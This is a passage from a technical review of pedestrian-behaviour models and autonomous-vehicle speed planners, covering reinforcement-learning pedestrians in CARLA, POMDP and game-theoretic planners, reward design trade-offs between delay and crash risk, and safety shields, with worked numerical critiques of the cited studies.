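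Nasernejad represented the reward with a Gaussian process, which estimates a smooth function without fixing its shape in advance. Similar situations get similar rewards, but the penalty for being near a car can rise slowly at first and then steeply. Reinforcement learning then found the best behaviour under the estimated reward. According to Nasernejad, this predicted the pedestrians' paths accurately, including when they swerved or changed speed.

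The thesis also contains a multi-agent version in which both the pedestrian and the driver learn. A neural network learns to distinguish recorded paths from simulated ones. The simulated road users receive rewards derived from this network and learn to produce paths that it classifies as recorded. The method assumes that road users usually, but not always, choose their best response to each other, much like in the quantal response equilibrium that the dual accumulator model reaches.

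Nasernejad, Sayed and Alsaleh found that a multi-agent model predicted evasive behaviour and post-encroachment times better than a single-agent one. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* reports a similar advantage over a single-agent model with a Gaussian process. But the models in that comparison also differ in the mathematical form of the reward, so the advantage may not come from modelling both road users.

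### One behaviour, many possible rewards

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, especially if the modeller doesn't know how well people judge traffic. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3 seconds to cross and is only just willing to go when she estimates the TTA at 5 seconds. Waiting would delay her by 1 second. If her estimates have a standard error of 1 second, the true TTA is too short in 2.3% of such cases, and her choice implies that a crash is as bad as losing 44 seconds. If the standard error is half a second, the risk is 0.003%, and the same choice implies that a crash is as bad as losing about 31,600 seconds.

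The two explanations lead to different predictions. If waiting caused a delay of 10 seconds instead of 1, the pedestrian with the lower crash penalty would accept an estimated gap of about 3.7 seconds, while the other would still require 4.7.

In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) object to models of near misses that assume road users see everything accurately, because such models have to attribute caution to the reward even when poor eyesight causes it.

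### Acting on noisy information

The alternative, called computational rationality, is to specify the reward and the human limits, then use reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour within those limits. It assumes that people do about as well as their eyes, brains and bodies allow.

The usual mathematical framework is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has five parts:

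- the states, such as the true positions and speeds of the pedestrian and the cars
- the actions she can take
- the transition rule, which gives the next state after each action
- the observations, which tell her only part of the state or contain errors
- the reward

Because she can't see the true state, she acts on a belief, an estimate of the state that includes how uncertain it is.

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, applied this to one pedestrian and one car. They assumed that people judge a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. For a car at distance d along the road, an error of ν radians in this angle gives a distance error with a standard deviation of about

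σ = d × (1 − h / (d × tan(arctan(h/d) + ν))),

where h is the pedestrian's eye height, 1.6 metres. If ν is 0.1, the error is 4 metres for a car 10 metres away, 11 metres at 20 metres and 29 metres at 40 metres.

A Kalman filter combines these rough glimpses into a belief. It predicts where the car should be now, then moves the prediction towards the new observation by a fraction

K = (variance of the prediction) / (variance of the prediction + variance of the observation).

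Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 20 metres with a standard deviation of 4, and a new glimpse gives an estimate of 31 metres with a standard deviation of 11. K is then 0.12, so the filter's estimate moves only to 21.3 metres. A single bad glimpse has little effect, but over many glimpses the estimates of the car's distance and speed become quite accurate.

Every tenth of a second, the simulated pedestrian chose whether to go. It received 20 points for crossing safely and lost 20 if the car hit it. It also received a small penalty for time and another for crossing when the car seemed close to arriving.

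Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the model with 20 people in a virtual reality experiment. The car approached at 25 or 50 km/h and either kept its speed or braked to a stop, regardless of what the participant did. They trained one neural network across a range of values for eyesight and for aversion to approaching cars, then chose the pair of values that best fitted each participant.

The model reproduced the familiar effects of TTA and speed on gap acceptance. It also reproduced pedestrians' tendency to start crossing earlier if a yielding car is slow and close, or if it stops further away. An earlier version, *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023), covered only two of these four patterns.

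Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the effect of speed on gap acceptance may be a sensible adaptation to imperfect vision rather than a bias. Their model supports this better than a fitted formula could, because its penalty for approaching cars depends only on the perceived TTA. A pedestrian with perfect vision would receive the same penalty from a fast car and a slow one with equal TTA, so the model's speed effect must come from noisy vision. But the model shows only that noisy vision could cause the effect, and in this small experiment the difference in acceptance between the two speeds was not statistically significant.

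### A pedestrian trained in CARLA

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues' pedestrian makes one decision about one car and can't change her mind. Wang, Ebel and colleagues extended the approach to several lanes and many cars in the driving simulator CARLA. Their pedestrian can revise her decision while crossing:

1. She observes the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, with an angular error of 0.1 radians.
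2. A Kalman filter estimates each vehicle's distance, speed and acceleration.
3. Every 0.3 seconds, a neural network chooses whether she stops, walks at 1.2 metres per second, runs at 3 metres per second or moves backwards at 2 metres per second.
4. She carries out a change of action after a random delay, 0.35 seconds on average.
5. CARLA moves her and the vehicles forward in steps of 0.1 seconds.

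Her reward has the following terms:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Being hit | −120 |
| Each 0.1 seconds that pass | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a vehicle | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Moving backwards | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

During training, the program places the simulated pedestrian at random crosswalks on one CARLA map with 35 to 45 vehicles, whose target speeds range from 20 to 50 km/h. Each attempt lasts at most a minute. The pedestrian can't see traffic lights, and the vehicles don't yield to it, although they brake for lights and for each other.

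The pedestrian is more impatient than the listed penalties suggest, because the training algorithm also discounts future rewards by 1% per decision. If she decides every 0.3 seconds, delaying a successful crossing by one second loses her about 1.3 points through discounting but only 0.2 through the time penalty, which was meant to represent her impatience.

The one-minute limit could also make the pedestrian reckless for reasons unrelated to human impatience, because she knows how much time has passed. Just before time runs out, staying at the kerb earns her nothing more, while a successful crossing earns her about 45 points and a collision loses her 120. Crossing then has the higher expected reward unless the chance of being hit exceeds about 27%.

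### Ten crossing phenomena

Wang, Ebel and colleagues tested the trained pedestrian against ten patterns found in studies of real people. They classed traffic density as low, medium or high and calculated how much the odds of a behaviour changed from one level to the next.

| Phenomenon | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Hesitation before stepping out | Odds multiplied by 11.7 per density level |
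| Impatience after waiting | More pedestrians had accepted a repeated gap as time passed |
| More crossing at longer TTA | Reproduced |
| More crossing before faster cars at equal TTA | Reproduced |
| Earlier start when the yielding car is slower | Reproduced |
| Earlier start when the car stops further away | Reproduced |
| Turning back after stepping out | Odds multiplied by 2.8 per level |
| Running or stepping back from danger | Odds multiplied by 1.1 for running and 2.3 for stepping back |
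| Crossing all lanes in one go | Less common in denser traffic |
| Crossing lane by lane | Odds multiplied by 2.3 per level |

The four results on TTA, speed and yielding are the most convincing because they come from controlled tests with 100 trials per condition and match the direction of the human data from the 2024 study. However, the exact times at which the simulated pedestrian starts to cross differ from the human data.

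The results on density are harder to interpret because of how Wang, Ebel and colleagues measured it. They counted the vehicles that passed near the crosswalk during each attempt, which lasts until the pedestrian has crossed, a vehicle has hit her or the minute is over. If one vehicle passes every 5 seconds, a pedestrian who crosses immediately in 6 seconds meets one or two, which counts as low density. If she hesitates for 40 seconds first, she meets about nine in the same traffic, which counts as high density. Hesitation can therefore raise the measured density, when density is supposed to explain hesitation. Turning back and crossing lane by lane also take time, so the same problem affects them. Counting vehicles per minute would avoid it.

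The impatience test has a different flaw. The researchers showed the pedestrian the same gap repeatedly and measured the share of pedestrians who had accepted it by each point in time, which can only rise. If noisy vision gave each pedestrian a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap, 41% would have crossed after five gaps without anyone becoming less patient. A better measure would be the probability that pedestrians who are still waiting accept the next gap. Wang, Ebel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues as evidence of impatience, but it found no significant effect of waiting time.

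The 70-metre limit on her vision probably explains some of the remaining behaviour. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 5 seconds, but she needs almost 12 seconds to walk across four lanes of 3.5 metres each. She can't know at the kerb whether the whole crossing will be safe, so she has good reason to pause halfway or turn back. Real pedestrians on a straight road can often see further.

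### Collisions and new maps

The researchers then measured how often the pedestrian reached the other side, stayed on her own side for the whole minute, or collided with a vehicle. They also tested her on a map she had not seen in training, first without further training and then after training on that map.

| | Crossed | Did not cross | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
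| New map | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

CARLA's built-in walker collided in 23.3% of attempts on the training map, about three times as often as the learned pedestrian. Wang, Ebel and colleagues conclude that their pedestrian is much closer to real people. It is closer, but it still collides far more often than they do. At its collision rate, the Milan crossing that Feliciani and colleagues studied would have had 44 collisions during their 75-minute video. Part of the difference is that CARLA's cars never give way to the pedestrian, whereas many drivers in Milan did.

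A high collision rate can be acceptable in stress testing, because careful pedestrians would rarely produce dangerous encounters. But it is a problem if engineers use the simulation to estimate how often a vehicle will hit someone or to decide how cautiously it should drive.

The pedestrian transferred fairly well to the new map, with almost the same share of successful crossings, though about a quarter more collisions. This shows that it did not merely memorise one street layout. But both maps belong to the same simulator, with the same kind of traffic and the same perception errors, so the test provides little evidence about real streets.

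Wang, Ebel and colleagues also trained their simulated pedestrian further in lighter, slower traffic where cars yielded much more. It then hesitated less, ran and stepped back less often, and walked across more smoothly. They describe this as adapting to local traffic norms. This is useful because an engineer could represent a city with courteous drivers without writing new rules for the pedestrian. But the researchers designed the courteous traffic themselves and did not compare the pedestrian's behavior with that of people in any particular city.

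### Pedestrian and driver learning together

In the original training, cars never brake for the pedestrian, so she can't learn that stepping out may make a driver yield. Wang, Dogar and Markkula therefore trained the pedestrian and the driver together. They simulated the staggered zebra crossing from Kalantari, Lin and colleagues' street study in Leeds, and compared the results with 34 encounters recorded in that study, each between one pedestrian and one car.

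The pedestrian chooses her speed, walking direction and where to look, and the driver chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The driver's acceleration changes gradually, and the pedestrian can change speed only when she begins a new step. Her view of the car gets worse when she looks away from it. In the model's formula, looking 10 degrees to one side multiplies the error in her perceived distance to the car by about eight.

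The simulated pedestrian, though, incurs no penalty for looking at the car and gains nothing by looking elsewhere, so her best policy is to watch it whenever it matters. The model can't explain why a real pedestrian looks at her phone unless the modeller adds a reward for doing so.

The reward also penalises discourteous driving. The driver loses 30 points for driving up to the crossing while a pedestrian is waiting close to it, and half a point for every second of delay, so yielding is worthwhile if it takes less than a minute. Like traffic law, the 30-point penalty favours the equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes first.

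Wang, Dogar and Markkula compared versions of their model with limits on vision, movement, both or neither. The version with both matched the recordings best. Limits on movement made changes of speed smoother, and limits on vision made both sides behave more cautiously and with more variation. Wang, Ebel and colleagues did not remove the limits from their model one by one, so it is unclear which of them produce its behaviour.

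The full model also beat behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions. Cloning had few encounters to learn from, however, so the full model's advantage may not hold with more data. The selection of encounters was also narrow. The researchers started with 311 pedestrians and kept only isolated pedestrian-car pairs that were near the crossing together for at least 6 seconds, which probably excluded many encounters in which one side passed quickly.

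### How much the modeller decides

*Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2023) classes multi-agent reinforcement learning as data-driven. The label suits inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the reward from recordings. It suits Wang, Ebel and colleagues' pedestrian model much less well, because the model learned entirely from simulated trials, and the modellers chose its reward and human limits, partly based on earlier experiments.

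Rule-based models share much of the theory behind those choices. *Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hand-written model based on psychological theories, in which road users adjust their speed intermittently and estimate the value of each possible action. The learned models keep these assumptions about perception and movement but replace the hand-written estimates of value with a neural network. This makes it easier to add lanes, cars and actions, because the modeller doesn't have to work out what a sensible pedestrian would do in each new situation.

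It also means that a wrong assumption can shape behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. The angular error of 0.1 radians is one example. A car 20 metres away appears only 0.08 radians below the horizon, so the assumed error is larger than the angle. Wang, Dogar and Markkula trained their road users with average errors between 0.01 and 0.1 radians, which at 20 metres correspond to distance errors from about 2 to 11 metres. Poor eyesight and a strong fear of crashes can both make a pedestrian wait, so a modeller who chooses the wrong error can hide the mistake by adjusting the reward.

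The assumptions matter most in emergencies, for which there is the least data. The pedestrian modelled by Wang, Ebel and colleagues moves backwards at 2 metres per second, faster than she walks forwards. If she has to move back 1 metre to avoid a car travelling at 10 metres per second, she needs 0.85 seconds, including the average delay of 0.35 seconds, and the car covers 8.5 metres in that time. If she could move back at only 1 metre per second, she would need 1.35 seconds and the car would cover 13.5 metres. A car 10 metres away would therefore hit only the slower pedestrian, even though both versions of the model could reproduce all ten phenomena.

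The training traffic also contains few situations that lead to serious crashes, such as a driver speeding far above 50 km/h. The network will still choose an action for a pedestrian who meets such a driver, but nothing in its training makes that action realistic. Recordings of near misses like those from Shanghai would allow a more demanding test. Researchers could place the simulated pedestrian where the real one stood a few seconds before the near miss, let the car follow its recorded path, and compare when the two pedestrians stopped, ran or stepped back.

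## How the vehicle chooses its speed

The vehicle's planner uses the pedestrian model's output to choose an acceleration several times a second, weighing the risk of a crash against delay and discomfort.

### A threshold for braking

The simplest planner compares two costs. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian will cross in front of the car, C the cost of hitting her and B the cost of braking. If not braking for a crossing pedestrian always led to a crash, the car should brake when

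p × C > B, or p > B/C.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s. Braking to a stop at a comfortable 2.5 m/s² takes 4 seconds and 20 metres. The car would otherwise cover that distance in 2 seconds, so braking loses 2 seconds. Speeding up again at the same rate loses another 2, so B is 4 seconds plus any time spent standing. If a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds, as in the earlier game examples, the car should brake when p is above 4%. If a crash is as bad as losing a million seconds, the threshold is 4 in a million, and the car will stop for almost anyone near the kerb.

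This rule is too cautious because it treats every moment as the last chance to brake. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 22 metres for a comfortable stop but only about 9 metres for an emergency stop at 7 m/s². Between these distances, it can wait to see what the pedestrian does, though it will have to brake harder if she steps out. If she does so one second after the car passes the 22-metre mark, the car is 12 metres away and needs to brake at 5 m/s².

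Let D be the extra cost of braking late, which includes discomfort and the added risk of a crash. Braking now costs B. Waiting costs B + D if she crosses and nothing if she doesn't, so the car should brake now when

p > B / (B + D).

If B is 4 seconds and D is 16, the threshold is 20%. The crash penalty still matters because it is part of D. If a crash is as bad as losing a million seconds, an added crash risk of one in 62,500 is enough to bring D to 16 seconds.

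### When braking changes the probability

The improved rule still goes wrong if the pedestrian reacts to the car. Suppose a car is 30 m away, travelling at 10 m/s, and predicts crossing with the illustrative logit model from the start of this report, in which U = −4 + TTA. The table shows how the predicted probability of crossing changes when the car holds its speed and when it brakes at 2.5 m/s².

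| Time | Holding speed: TTA | Holding speed: probability | Braking: TTA | Braking: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 s | 27% | 3.0 s | 27% |
| 1 s | 2.0 s | 12% | 2.8 s | 24% |
| 2 s | 1.0 s | 5% | 3.0 s | 27% |
| 3 s | car arrives | – | 4.5 s | 62% |

With a threshold of 20%, the car starts to brake immediately. The probability then never drops below 20%, so the car keeps braking until it stops 10 metres short of the crossing point. If it had held its speed for the first second, it would have carried on under the same rule. Whichever action the car takes first, the rule then favours continuing it, much as the crossing game has one equilibrium in which the car goes and another in which it yields.

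To choose between the actions, a planner needs a separate forecast for each:

cost of action = Σ P(response, given the action) × cost of that action and response.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out with a probability of 12% if the car holds its speed and 90% if it brakes. By holding speed, the car loses 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 seconds on average. By braking, it loses 4 seconds if she goes and, say, 7 if she hesitates while the car waits, for an average of 4.3 seconds. The car therefore loses less by holding speed, whereas a single forecast of, say, 50% for both actions would have made it brake.

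### Planning around a fixed forecast

A predict-then-plan system makes one forecast, for example with a crossing classifier, and then chooses a speed to suit it. Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, simulated a car that slows just enough to arrive when the pedestrian has finished crossing. The calculation uses the car's speed, its distance from the crossing, the length of the crossing and the pedestrian's walking speed. If the car is 30 m away at 5 m/s and the pedestrian will take 6.7 seconds to walk 9 m, the car brakes at 0.38 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, then holds 4.4 m/s and arrives as the pedestrian reaches the far side.

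The car makes this plan once, when it detects her. If the plan assumes a walking speed of 1.35 metres per second but she walks at 1, she will be 2.3 metres from the far side when the car arrives. Frequent replanning would correct this mistake, but it would not account for how the car's braking affects her decision.

Chen and colleagues based their simulated pedestrians on 2,973 encounters recorded by university buses in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Each pedestrian chose a walking speed to suit the approaching vehicle and then kept it, so the simulation couldn't show how later braking might change that choice. Their evaluation method is more useful. They test the automated car and a simulated human driver with the same pedestrian. They propose accepting a driving strategy only if its passing time and crash rate both stay below set limits, so a car can't meet both limits simply by stopping for everyone.

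Varga, Yang and Hohmann (2023), in *Intention-Aware Decision-Making for Mixed Intersection Scenarios*, feed the forecast into a set of rules:

1. A neural network estimates the pedestrian's position, speed and crossing intention, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If the car can pass safely before she arrives, it goes.
3. Otherwise, it stops if she is on the crossing, walking close to the road or approaching quickly, or if her estimated intention is high.
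4. The planner sets the acceleration in proportion to the difference between the car's current speed and its target speed, which is zero when it has to stop.

Engineers can trace each decision to a rule, and the program needs little computing power. But if the network wrongly predicts that someone standing at the kerb wants to cross, the car could wait indefinitely. Varga, Yang and Hohmann therefore multiply the estimated intention to cross by 0.9^(kt), where t is the time since the encounter began. If k is 1 per second, the estimate halves every 6.6 seconds, and eventually the car moves off.

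This resolves the deadlock, but the passing of time is not evidence that the pedestrian no longer wants to cross. Someone who takes longer to decide may be ready just as the car starts to move. The car will stop again if she begins to walk, so the main problem is probably confusion, although a slow reaction by either side could make it dangerous. The published results show only two example encounters and give no collision rate.

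### Simulating the pedestrian's response

An interaction-aware planner predicts how the pedestrian will respond to each action the vehicle could take. One way to do this is model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner simulates the next few seconds for different sequences of accelerations and picks the sequence that minimizes an objective function. It applies the first acceleration, measures the result and starts again.

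Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, use a simple formula for the pedestrian's speed:

speed = normal walking speed / (1 + exp(−M + c)).

M is the car's arrival time minus the pedestrian's arrival time at the point where their paths cross, and c represents her caution. Suppose she normally walks at 1.4 metres per second, is 2.8 metres from that point, and c is 2. If the car is 30 metres away at 10 metres per second, M is 1 second and her predicted speed is 0.38 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second instead, M is 4 seconds and her predicted speed is 1.23 metres per second. The planner can therefore predict that slowing down will encourage her to cross.

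The cost function penalises acceleration and departures from the desired speed, and it rises as the car and pedestrian get closer. The planner also has to keep a minimum distance and stay within limits on speed and acceleration.

The pedestrian formula gives an average that may not match any pedestrian's behaviour. Varga, Brand and colleagues also interpret its output as a probability, so in the model a pedestrian with a 27% chance of crossing walks at 27% of her normal speed. A real pedestrian usually either waits or walks. A vehicle that plans for someone creeping into the road may drive too slowly if she waits and too fast if she walks.

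In *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025) present a planner that designs the car's motion around a particular reaction, such as the pedestrian crossing first. It then uses the probability that the pedestrian will cross to check that the motion is likely to produce this reaction. They tested the planner only in simulation.

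Varga, Brand and colleagues' planner also relaxes its minimum distance. Until the pedestrian is in the crossing zone, the planner multiplies this distance by her estimated intention, so an estimate of 0.2 reduces a minimum of 5 metres to 1 metre. They write that such limits formally ensure safety, but the guarantee depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

### A test with people at the kerb

Varga, Brand and colleagues tested their planner with 25 people, who walked in front of a projected street while sensors tracked their movement. Participants used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross. They encountered the predictive planner, a version of the 2023 rules, and a cautious car that stopped for people near the road regardless of their intention.

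The measured results come from encounters in which participants approached the road, hesitated and then either crossed or let the car pass. One participant could not remember which car was which, so the preferences come from the other 24.

| | Cautious car | Rules | Predictive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, pedestrian crosses | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Duration, car passes first | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
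| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Both systems that used the joystick signal resolved encounters faster than the cautious car when the pedestrian let the car pass. When she crossed, the predictive planner was only a second faster on average. Its times also varied widely, because it sometimes kept adjusting the car's speed when a pedestrian hesitated in the road. Durations did not differ statistically significantly between the rules and the predictive planner.

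The predictive planner and the rules differed significantly only in average time to collision when the car passed first, which was 7.6 seconds for the planner and 7.9 for the rules. Varga, Brand and colleagues credit the planner with a slight advantage here, but they treat higher values as safer, which would favor the rules.

On the same measure, the cautious car's averages are above 40 seconds, which looks extremely safe but partly reflects how long the car stood still. The formula divides the distance by the car's speed, or by 0.05 metres per second if the car is slower than that, so a car standing 3 metres away scores 60 seconds. The time spent standing still is also why the cautious car's encounters took so long. The study gives no collision rates.

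Varga, Brand and colleagues suggest that prediction will be more useful in complicated traffic. They have not tested this, but it is plausible because a few rules can cover one pedestrian and one car quite well. The car also avoided the hardest part of the job, because the joystick signalled what the pedestrian wanted. On a real street, the car would have to estimate this from her behaviour, and its advantage over the cautious car could be smaller.

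### Planning with an uncertain pedestrian

A POMDP lets the planner consider several explanations of the pedestrian's behaviour at once. The planner assigns each a probability, updates the probabilities as she moves, and chooses an action that works well on average. The uncertainty here is about how she makes decisions, whereas Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues used a POMDP to model her uncertainty about the car.

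*Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning* (Dang, 2026) combines a POMDP with a behavioural game in which players reason to different depths. A level-0 player treats the other as a stationary obstacle, so a level-0 pedestrian may step out. A level-1 player responds as if the other were level-0, so a level-1 pedestrian expects the car to keep going and waits. A level-2 player responds as if the other were level-1.

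Players make mistakes, as in the dual accumulator model. Players with a higher rationality, λ, make fewer, and those with λ = 0 choose at random.

The car repeats the following steps every 0.8 seconds:

1. It observes the pedestrian's last action and updates its estimates of her level and rationality.
2. A neural network trained on people's driving in virtual reality suggests an acceleration, and the program samples others around it.
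3. For each level of reasoning, a tree search simulates many ways the encounter could continue and averages their rewards.
4. The planner combines the results according to the estimated probability of each level and chooses an acceleration.

Suppose the car assigns a 30% chance that the pedestrian is level 0 and a 70% chance that she is level 1. If a level-0 pedestrian has an 80% chance of stepping out and a level-1 pedestrian has a 10% chance, seeing her step out raises the chance that she is level 0 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07) = 77%.

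In one of Dang's simulations, a car 34 metres away and travelling at 9.3 m/s predicted that the pedestrian would wait, but Dang had programmed her to cross. After 1.6 seconds and some 15 metres, the car was braking at 3.1 m/s², and it slowed to about 2 m/s. Each new decision can come up to 0.8 seconds after the pedestrian moves, in which time a car at 10 m/s travels 8 metres. Dang notes that a faster processor or a smaller search would shorten this delay.

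Dang took 100 starting situations from a virtual reality experiment in which people had driven and walked, then ran each one 100 times. No real pedestrian interacted with the planner.

| | People driving in virtual reality | Dang's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Car yielded | 51% | 75% |
| Average speed | 9.47 m/s | 9.60 m/s |
| Average jerk | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the strongest acceleration or braking | 2.23 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

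Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a lower value means a smoother ride. The planner yielded more often than the human drivers without losing speed, but it hit the pedestrian in 0.15% of runs. If each of the 585 pedestrians in the Milan video had met a car using this planner once, there would have been a collision about every 85 minutes. Dang attributes the collisions to the random choices in the behavioural model and the search, but a real car would still need a way to prevent them.

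The collision rate also depended on the car's initial estimate of the pedestrian's rationality. It was 2.76% with an estimate of 1, 0.15% with an estimate of 10 and 0.08% with an estimate of 100. With the lowest estimate, the car assumed that pedestrians were unpredictable, predicted their actions less accurately and had to correct its speed more sharply.

Dang chose 10 over 100 to leave the car more room to adapt to real people. That caution makes sense, because the simulated pedestrians follow the same kind of model that the planner uses to predict them, so the planner will look better in this test than it would with people who reason differently. The Sequential Chicken controller also uses a game to predict the pedestrian, but Soni and Fox tested it with real people, at very low speed.

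### Learning to drive by trial and error

MPC and tree search simulate possible futures while the car is driving. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation beforehand, training a policy in trials with simulated pedestrians. On the road, the policy turns the current observations directly into an acceleration, which takes little computing time.

Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, trained policies with different degrees of consideration for the pedestrian. Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much someone values other people's welfare relative to their own. They express it as an angle φ in the reward:

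reward = cos φ × car's reward + sin φ × pedestrian's reward.

At 0°, only the car's reward counts. At 45°, the car's and the pedestrian's rewards count equally, and at 80° the weights are 0.17 for the car and 0.98 for the pedestrian.

Counting the pedestrian's time can reverse the car's decision. In the earlier example, the car lost an average of 2.4 seconds by holding its speed and 4.3 by braking. Suppose the pedestrian loses 3 seconds whenever she doesn't step out. Her average loss is then 2.6 seconds if the car holds its speed and 0.3 if it brakes. The combined losses are 5.0 seconds for holding speed and 4.6 for braking, so the car should brake if its planner gives her time and the car's equal weight.

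Crosato, Shum and colleagues' policy takes five numbers as input: the car's speed, and two each for the pedestrian's velocity and relative position. It outputs an acceleration or deceleration of up to 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²). The car gains 40 points for reaching the end of the road and loses 100 for a collision, and a further penalty discourages delay. The pedestrian's reward grows with her speed if she is crossing in front of the car, but shrinks if the car is very close.

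At 0°, the trained car sometimes accelerated to keep the pedestrian from crossing. At 80°, it slowed early to let the pedestrian cross. Intermediate values can cause problems. *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Crosato, 2023) reports that a car trained at 50° in an earlier experiment kept changing its acceleration, and that the simulated pedestrian hesitated too.

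The training algorithm also affected comfort and caution. Crosato compared two common algorithms, SAC and PPO, and found that cars trained with SAC stopped 30% earlier and stayed 1.5 metres further from pedestrians. The PPO cars accelerated and braked 20% more smoothly.

None of the policies hit a pedestrian in two sets of 1,000 simulated encounters, even though the pedestrians in the second set ignored the car. However, no real people took part, and a policy with a true collision rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a collision. With braking limited to 0.3 g, the car also needs 17 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, nearly twice the distance of an emergency stop.

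### What the simulated pedestrian teaches

A learned policy's quality is limited by the simulated pedestrians it trains with. When Crosato, Shum and colleagues first used their new, more cautious pedestrian, every policy became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. The pedestrian usually waited, so the car seldom learned that it could earn the reward for her progress by braking to let her cross.

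Training the car for the first half with a reckless pedestrian who always crossed, then switching to the cautious one, solved the problem. The reward formula stayed the same, so how courteously the car drove depended on which pedestrians it had met and in what order. If real pedestrians are bolder, slower or less attentive than those in the simulator, the policy may again learn the wrong behaviour, and testing it with the same kind of simulated pedestrian won't reveal this.

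More varied simulated pedestrians, such as the one that Wang, Ebel and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, could reduce this risk. Another approach is offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored driving data instead of new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) applies it to a zebra crossing partly hidden by a van. In one simulated run, the car braked sharply before the crossing and waited until everyone had left it. But stored data can't show how a pedestrian would have responded to an action the car never took.

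### How rewards trade speed for risk

The reward also determines how much danger the car accepts to save time. Suppose a designer deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 100 for a crash. A policy that maximises reward will accept an added crash risk of up to 4% to save 4 seconds, which matches the first braking threshold. The designer may not have meant to allow that risk, but training will produce a policy that takes it wherever doing so increases the reward in the simulator. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) combines a collision penalty, a reward for reaching the goal and an incentive to keep up speed, so it also has to balance crash risk against time.

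Giving more weight to the pedestrian's reward does not necessarily help the pedestrian. In Crosato, Shum and colleagues' formula, the collision penalty is part of the car's reward, so a weighting angle of 80° reduces it from 100 points to 17. The reward for the pedestrian's progress gains weight, but it includes no collision penalty. Keeping the collision penalty outside the weighting would avoid this reduction.

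Dang's planner also uses a reward, and one of its terms can discourage careful driving. At each step, a stationary car loses 5 points, while a moving car loses its distance to the goal divided by its speed. A car 20 metres from the goal and moving at 2 metres per second therefore loses 10 points, twice as many as if it had stopped. Before weighting, three such steps add up to the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 10 metres per second. Dang acknowledges that the weights may need recalibration in new places, but did not test how sensitive the results were to them.

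Crosato's thesis shows how these problems can get worse in busier traffic. Its simulated car had to get through a junction with other vehicles and a pedestrian, and could only brake, accelerate or keep its speed. At a junction it had not trained on, it collided with another road user in 21% of runs at 0°, 12% at 50° and 18% at 80°. It also ran out of time in 28% of runs at 80°, compared with 2% at 50°. The most considerate car was therefore much slower than the 50° car and less safe, although its waiting helped other vehicles get through.

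### Overriding the policy

Crosato concludes that a learned policy needs an additional safety layer. The layer checks each command before the car carries it out and replaces any that looks too dangerous. The learned policy can then choose the car's speed in ordinary encounters, and the safety layer can override it in an emergency.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a probabilistic shield for automated parking that uses a model of how the car and pedestrian might move next. For each command, the shield calculates the highest probability of avoiding a collision that the car could still achieve afterwards. If this probability is too low, the shield changes the command. It is meant to intervene earlier and more gently than an automatic emergency brake that considers only the expected time to collision. The shield does not guarantee safety, because it allows some risk.

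A layer that allowed no risk would make the car very slow. Suppose a pedestrian near the kerb could enter the car's path in t seconds. The car is safe from a frontal collision if it can either stop before reaching her or get its front past her before she arrives. For this to hold wherever the car is when she starts to move, its speed must not exceed

v = 2a(t − r),

where a is its maximum braking and r its reaction time. If she is 1 metre from the car's path and walks at 1.35 metres per second, t is 0.74 seconds. With braking of 7 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car may drive at 7.6 metres per second (27 km/h). If the layer also has to allow for her running at 3 metres per second, the limit drops to 1.9 metres per second (7 km/h).

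The car would take 2 seconds to pass a 20-metre stretch of pavement at 10 metres per second, 2.6 seconds at the walking limit, and almost 11 seconds at the running limit. On a busy street, a layer that slows the car for every possible sprint would bring back the freezing robot problem.

A shield can permit higher speeds by treating a pedestrian's sudden sprint as unlikely, but it then needs a pedestrian model to estimate that probability. If the shield and the policy use the same model, one wrong assumption can cause both to classify a dangerous command as safe. An emergency brake based on time to collision depends less on predicting the pedestrian's behavior, but it may not act until the pedestrian is already in the car's path, when there may be too little room to stop.

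## Rule-based and data-driven models tested on the same data

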